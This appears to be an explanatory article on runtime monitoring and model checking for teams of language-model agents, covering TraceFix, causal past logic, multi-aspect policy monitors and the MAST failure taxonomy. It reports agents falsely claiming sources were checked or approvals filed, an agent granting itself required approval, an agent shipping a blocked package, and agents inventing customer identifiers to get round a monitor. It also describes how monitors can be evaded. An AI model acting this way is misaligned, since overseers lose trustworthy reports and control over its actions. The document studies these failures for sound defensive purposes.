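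Another language model can act as the labelling function. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) found models very effective at labelling single propositions. It also asked models to evaluate whole temporal patterns, stated in informal English, in precise English, or in precise English with the LTL formula, but none of these versions reliably improved accuracy. This supports having the model judge one proposition at a time and an ordinary program evaluate the formula.

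Even a good judge makes mistakes, and they add up over a long run, as small collision risks do. Under a ban such as G ¬leak, one false alarm can stop the team, and one missed leak violates the rule.

Error rates are higher for propositions that are harder to judge. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o1 model to label failures such as "ignored another agent's input". Its labels matched those of human experts 94 per cent of the time, but that figure is easy to reach because most possible failures are absent from any given run. The model missed 23 per cent of the failures the experts had marked, and 17 per cent of the failures it reported were wrong.

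A judge that reads only messages must also rely on what the agents write. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent that filed a result with the words "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four sources. In another run, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead could find no approval record. From these messages, a judge could easily label both pieces of work as checked.

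The designer can avoid some of this by using the tool log to define "checked" as true once the checker has opened every cited source since the last edit. A program can decide that without a judge. But the log shows only that the checker opened the sources, so a judge must still decide whether it compared them properly.

### Searching a protocol for deadlocks

Another way to avoid the problem of endless text is to leave the text out of the model and verify only how the agents coordinate. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, use a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to design the coordination protocol and a model checker to test it:

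1. From a description of the task, the language model lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels between them. Each channel has a fixed set of message labels, such as "accept" and "revise". This list is the protocol's topology.
2. The model writes out each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation similar to program code. Where an agent has a choice, the code contains every branch.
3. A model checker called TLC searches all possible orders of steps and all branches for a violation.
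4. If TLC finds one, it returns the run that leads to it. The language model uses this counterexample to revise the steps, and TLC searches again.

A reviewer's 500-word comment thus becomes a single label, which makes the number of states manageable. TLC also needs limits on the model, which by default allow at most three waiting messages per channel.

TLC checks that two agents never hold the same lock (exclusive access to a shared resource) at the same time and that the team never reaches a deadlock, a state in which no agent can act although some have not finished. It also checks that no agent finishes while holding a lock and that no messages remain unread at the end.

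The researchers tested the method on 48 tasks from 16 scenarios, such as software development and drug discovery, with three to seven agents each.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Passed at first attempt | Needed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| medium | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| hard | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| all | 48 | 30 (62.5%) | 18 |

All 18 remaining protocols passed after one to four repairs. The largest had 7.7 million states, and every final check took less than a minute. Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repairs. The nine tasks that involved only locks passed without repair, because the language model used the well-known method of having every agent acquire locks in alphabetical order. The mistakes involved messages, especially when an agent might have to repeat a step.

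### A repaired deadlock

In one hard task, seven agents write a survey paper. Four researchers each write a section, a data analyst makes their figures, a reviewer comments, and an editor assembles the paper. In the first protocol, TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps:

1. The analyst handles one request from each researcher and stops.
2. The reviewer tells researcher D to revise.
3. D asks the analyst for new figures and waits for a reply that will never come.
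4. The reviewer waits for D's revision, and the editor waits for the reviewer's approval.

If the reviewer accepts every section at once, the paper gets finished and nobody notices the fault. The repaired analyst takes requests from any researcher in any order and stops only when all four are done. A second repair corrected the same mistake in the reviewer, which had been counting approvals.

### Running the verified protocol

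Agents can still depart from a protocol that has passed the check. Xia and colleagues put each agent's verified steps into its prompt and added a monitor that rejects any message or lock request outside the topology. They compared this arrangement with three others in 3,456 simulated runs, covering all 48 tasks, two smaller OpenAI models, three levels of injected faults and three repetitions. The table gives the results for the stronger model, gpt-5-mini. In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress.

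| How the team ran | Met every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| protocol in prompts, with monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| protocol in prompts, without topology checks | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| a program handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| free conversation in a chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The strictest arrangement had the fewest deadlocks but often left tasks unfinished, because the program could not adapt when a tool failed. With the weaker model, gpt-5-nano, average task completion fell by about 15 points in the two arrangements that enforced the protocol and by 30 to 36 points in the other two.

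The researchers tested the contribution of model checking separately, because these runs do not isolate it. They used 15 tasks, each with one protocol that had passed TLC and one that had failed, and kept the monitor the same. Deadlock and livelock fell from 42 of 135 runs (31.1 per cent) with the failed protocols to 19 of 135 (14.1 per cent) with the verified ones. The average gain over all 48 tasks would be smaller, since 30 of the first drafts needed no repair.

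One in seven verified runs still stalled, largely because the monitor doesn't check the order of steps. If the data analyst ignores its prompt and stops after four requests, it has sent no forbidden message, so the monitor rejects nothing and the deadlock that TLC removed returns. Repairs change the agents' steps but not the topology, so a check against the topology cannot distinguish the repaired protocol from the faulty one. Xia and colleagues suggest also tracking each agent's progress through its steps.

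The specification does not cover other failures. TLC did not check liveness, because a reviewer may have good reason to reject a section any number of times. A reviewer who rejects everything forever therefore passes the check. A researcher who submits an empty section also passes, because the model includes the label "submit" but not the quality of the work.

The model may also omit something the real team does. When TLC ran out of time, some repairs simplified how agents retry failed steps, so the verified protocol no longer covered all the behaviour the task required. Across the 15 test tasks, verification clearly helped when the original fault was a deadlock, but results were mixed when it was a timeout.

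### Decisions without a shared clock

TLC checks cases where messages arrive late before the team starts. During a run, an agent has to decide using only the messages that have reached it so far. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) presents a logic for such decisions.

In the main example, a committer decides whether to merge a new version of some code, after a test runner and a security agent have examined it. The condition on the tests is

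@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed).

Here "candidate" is the version in question. The operator @TestRunner refers to the test runner's latest event visible to the committer, where "visible" means that a chain of messages leads from the event to the committer's decision. "Since", written φ S ψ, is the past counterpart of "until" and means that ψ was true at some step and φ has been true at every step after it. The formula requires the latest visible tests to be for the same version and to have passed, with no later failure or restart up to the test runner's latest visible event.

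| Order | What happens | Condition at the committer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 7 passes its tests, and the test runner sends the result. | false |
| 2 | The result reaches the committer. | true |
| 3 | A further test of version 7 fails, and the test runner sends a correction. | true |
| 4 | The committer merges version 7. | true |
| 5 | The correction reaches the committer. | false |

The committer has merged faulty code without violating its rule. A monitor with a central log of all events would have blocked the merge, but the committer has no such log. The logic ensures that each agent's decision fits the information it has, which may be out of date. A designer who cannot accept this has to change the protocol, for example by making the test runner finish every test before it reports a pass.

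To evaluate the formula, each agent records how many events it has learned of from every agent, and the truth values of the formula's parts at the latest event from each. It attaches this record to every message it sends. The receiver copies only the entries with higher counts than its own, so a delayed message cannot overwrite more recent information. Bollig proves that the result always agrees with the definition of the logic, and checks the theorem in the proof language Lean.

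For the code-review rule, the monitor takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and adds 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, raising the number of agents from 2 to 32 increased the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

Bracket placement also matters here, because if S is outside the @ operator, the formula is evaluated over the committer's history instead of the test runner's. A coding agent running GPT-6 Astra made this mistake in one of three attempts to write such a rule, then corrected it after its own tests failed.

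### Splitting a policy clause into three parts

Many written policies combine different kinds of requirements. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, split a policy clause into spatial, temporal and textual parts and give each part its own monitor. They tested the method on single agents' tool calls, but the same kind of monitor could check a team's calls.

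One of their examples is an agent that plans medical evacuations. An aircraft with a protective medical marking must not carry military supplies across the front line. The agent requests the marking, plans a route across the line, amends the cargo list and orders the crossing. The list's cargo field still looks harmless, but a free-text note mentions ammunition. No single call is forbidden, so a filter that examines calls one at a time allows them all. The three monitors divide the question:

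- **Spatial:** Is the aircraft beyond the line?
- **Temporal:** Has it received the marking and kept it?
- **Textual:** Does the note mention military supplies?

Crossing the line is lawful in itself, so the spatial part only determines whether the rule applies. Each of the other parts returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. "Presumably" means the verdict rests on a guess, such as one based on wording. The worst verdict becomes the overall verdict. The designer chooses whether a presumed violation blocks the call or sends it to a human. The system first evaluates each call on a copy of the simulated world, so a blocked call has no effect.

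The researchers wrote nine attacks and nine harmless sequences for this setting.

| Monitoring | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 0 |
| any one part | 7 | 0 |
| spatial and textual parts (the best pair) | 3 | 0 |
| all three, presumed violations go to a human | 1 | 0 |
| all three, presumed violations blocked | 0 | 0 |
| each call examined alone | 6 | 3 |

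Nine attacks are too few to establish a low failure rate, and the researchers designed them to test rules they had written themselves. The full system also made no mistakes in 400 randomly varied sequences of the same types. However, its textual monitor searches only for a fixed list of cues, so an attacker can defeat it by paraphrasing.

The researchers also found ways around their own rules. Three tools could copy or create a medical record in a forbidden place without going through the spatial check, and the agent could grant itself the approval that the temporal rule required. The researchers then routed every such tool through the check and accepted approvals only from someone other than the agent. In a team, the designer also has to decide whose approval counts, or two agents could approve each other's requests.

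The framework cannot express liveness requirements such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility". In 400 simulated missions with a simple programmed planner, it reduced violations from 77 per cent to zero, while deliveries of the patient's record fell from 100 to 85 per cent. In all 60 failed deliveries, no permitted destination was reachable.

### How many failures come from the specification?

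Cemri and colleagues developed MAST, a classification that sorts the failures in 1,642 runs of language-model teams into 14 types. Researchers often cite it as evidence that poor specifications are the main cause of such failures. Xia and colleagues, for instance, cite it to support the claim that gaps in specification and orchestration dominate.

The figures support a narrower claim. The largest of MAST's three groups, "system design issues", accounts for 44.2 per cent of all failures, but most of these are agents repeating steps or not noticing that they have finished. Disobeying the task specification accounts for 11.8 per cent of all failures, and disobeying an assigned role for 1.5 per cent. Even these may result from a badly organised team or a weak model rather than from the wording. The percentages also changed between revisions of the paper. For that reason, *Maat* (2026), which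 proposes fixed checks on the work agents hand to one another, omits the figures for individual types.

The six most common types differ in what a monitor would need to detect them:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | What a monitor would need |
|---|---|---|
| repeating steps | 15.7% | a record of earlier steps |
| acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% | a judge |
| not noticing that the task is complete | 12.4% | a test for completion |
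| disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | depends on the requirement |
| checking work incorrectly | 9.1% | an independent test or a judge |
| checking too little or not at all | 8.2% | a record of checks, and a judge of their depth |

In 28 per cent of the failures, agents repeated steps or didn't notice that they had finished. Both are failures to make progress, which the properties that TLC checked mostly don't cover.

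Better instructions help. With the same model, clearer role descriptions raised the success rate of one team of software-writing agents by 9.4 percentage points. Adding a check of the program against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6 points.

The models in the MAST data include GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama, which date from 2023 to early 2025, so the shares may be quite different for current teams. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They report which failures occurred but not how often. Their agents also worked for different people or organisations, sometimes with opposed interests, so the study is not a direct update of MAST.

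In none of those runs did an agent go back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Such checks happened only where the protocol enforced them, for example by comparing two results automatically. In one software task, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the release engineer shipped it anyway. A rule against this needs no judge:

G(ship → (¬block S approve)).

A specification for a team of language-model agents can allow a package to be released only if the security agent has approved it and has not blocked it since. A monitor can enforce this rule if "approve" and "block" are fixed message labels and every release goes through a tool the monitor controls.

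### The state of the field

Few verification systems cover interactions between agents. In a survey whose main literature search ended in May 2026, Dantas and colleagues compare seven systems by the kinds of safety they address. Only one addresses multi-agent safety, and only partly. Checking each agent separately cannot detect collusion or errors that spread because agents trust one another. The survey also finds that existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task may need hundreds.

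Blocking dangerous actions may not be enough even for one agent. In a study of customer-service tasks that the survey describes, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding, and of six of the survey's eight other main claims, as "very low" because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. The customer-service study tested only two models, both with openly available weights.

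The evacuation planner did much better, completing a permitted delivery in 80.5 per cent of the missions in which the monitor had refused a call. The monitor reported which part of the rule had failed, and the planner was programmed to try another destination after a spatial refusal or request approval after a temporal one. A language-model agent can receive the same information, but it is not guaranteed to respond the same way.
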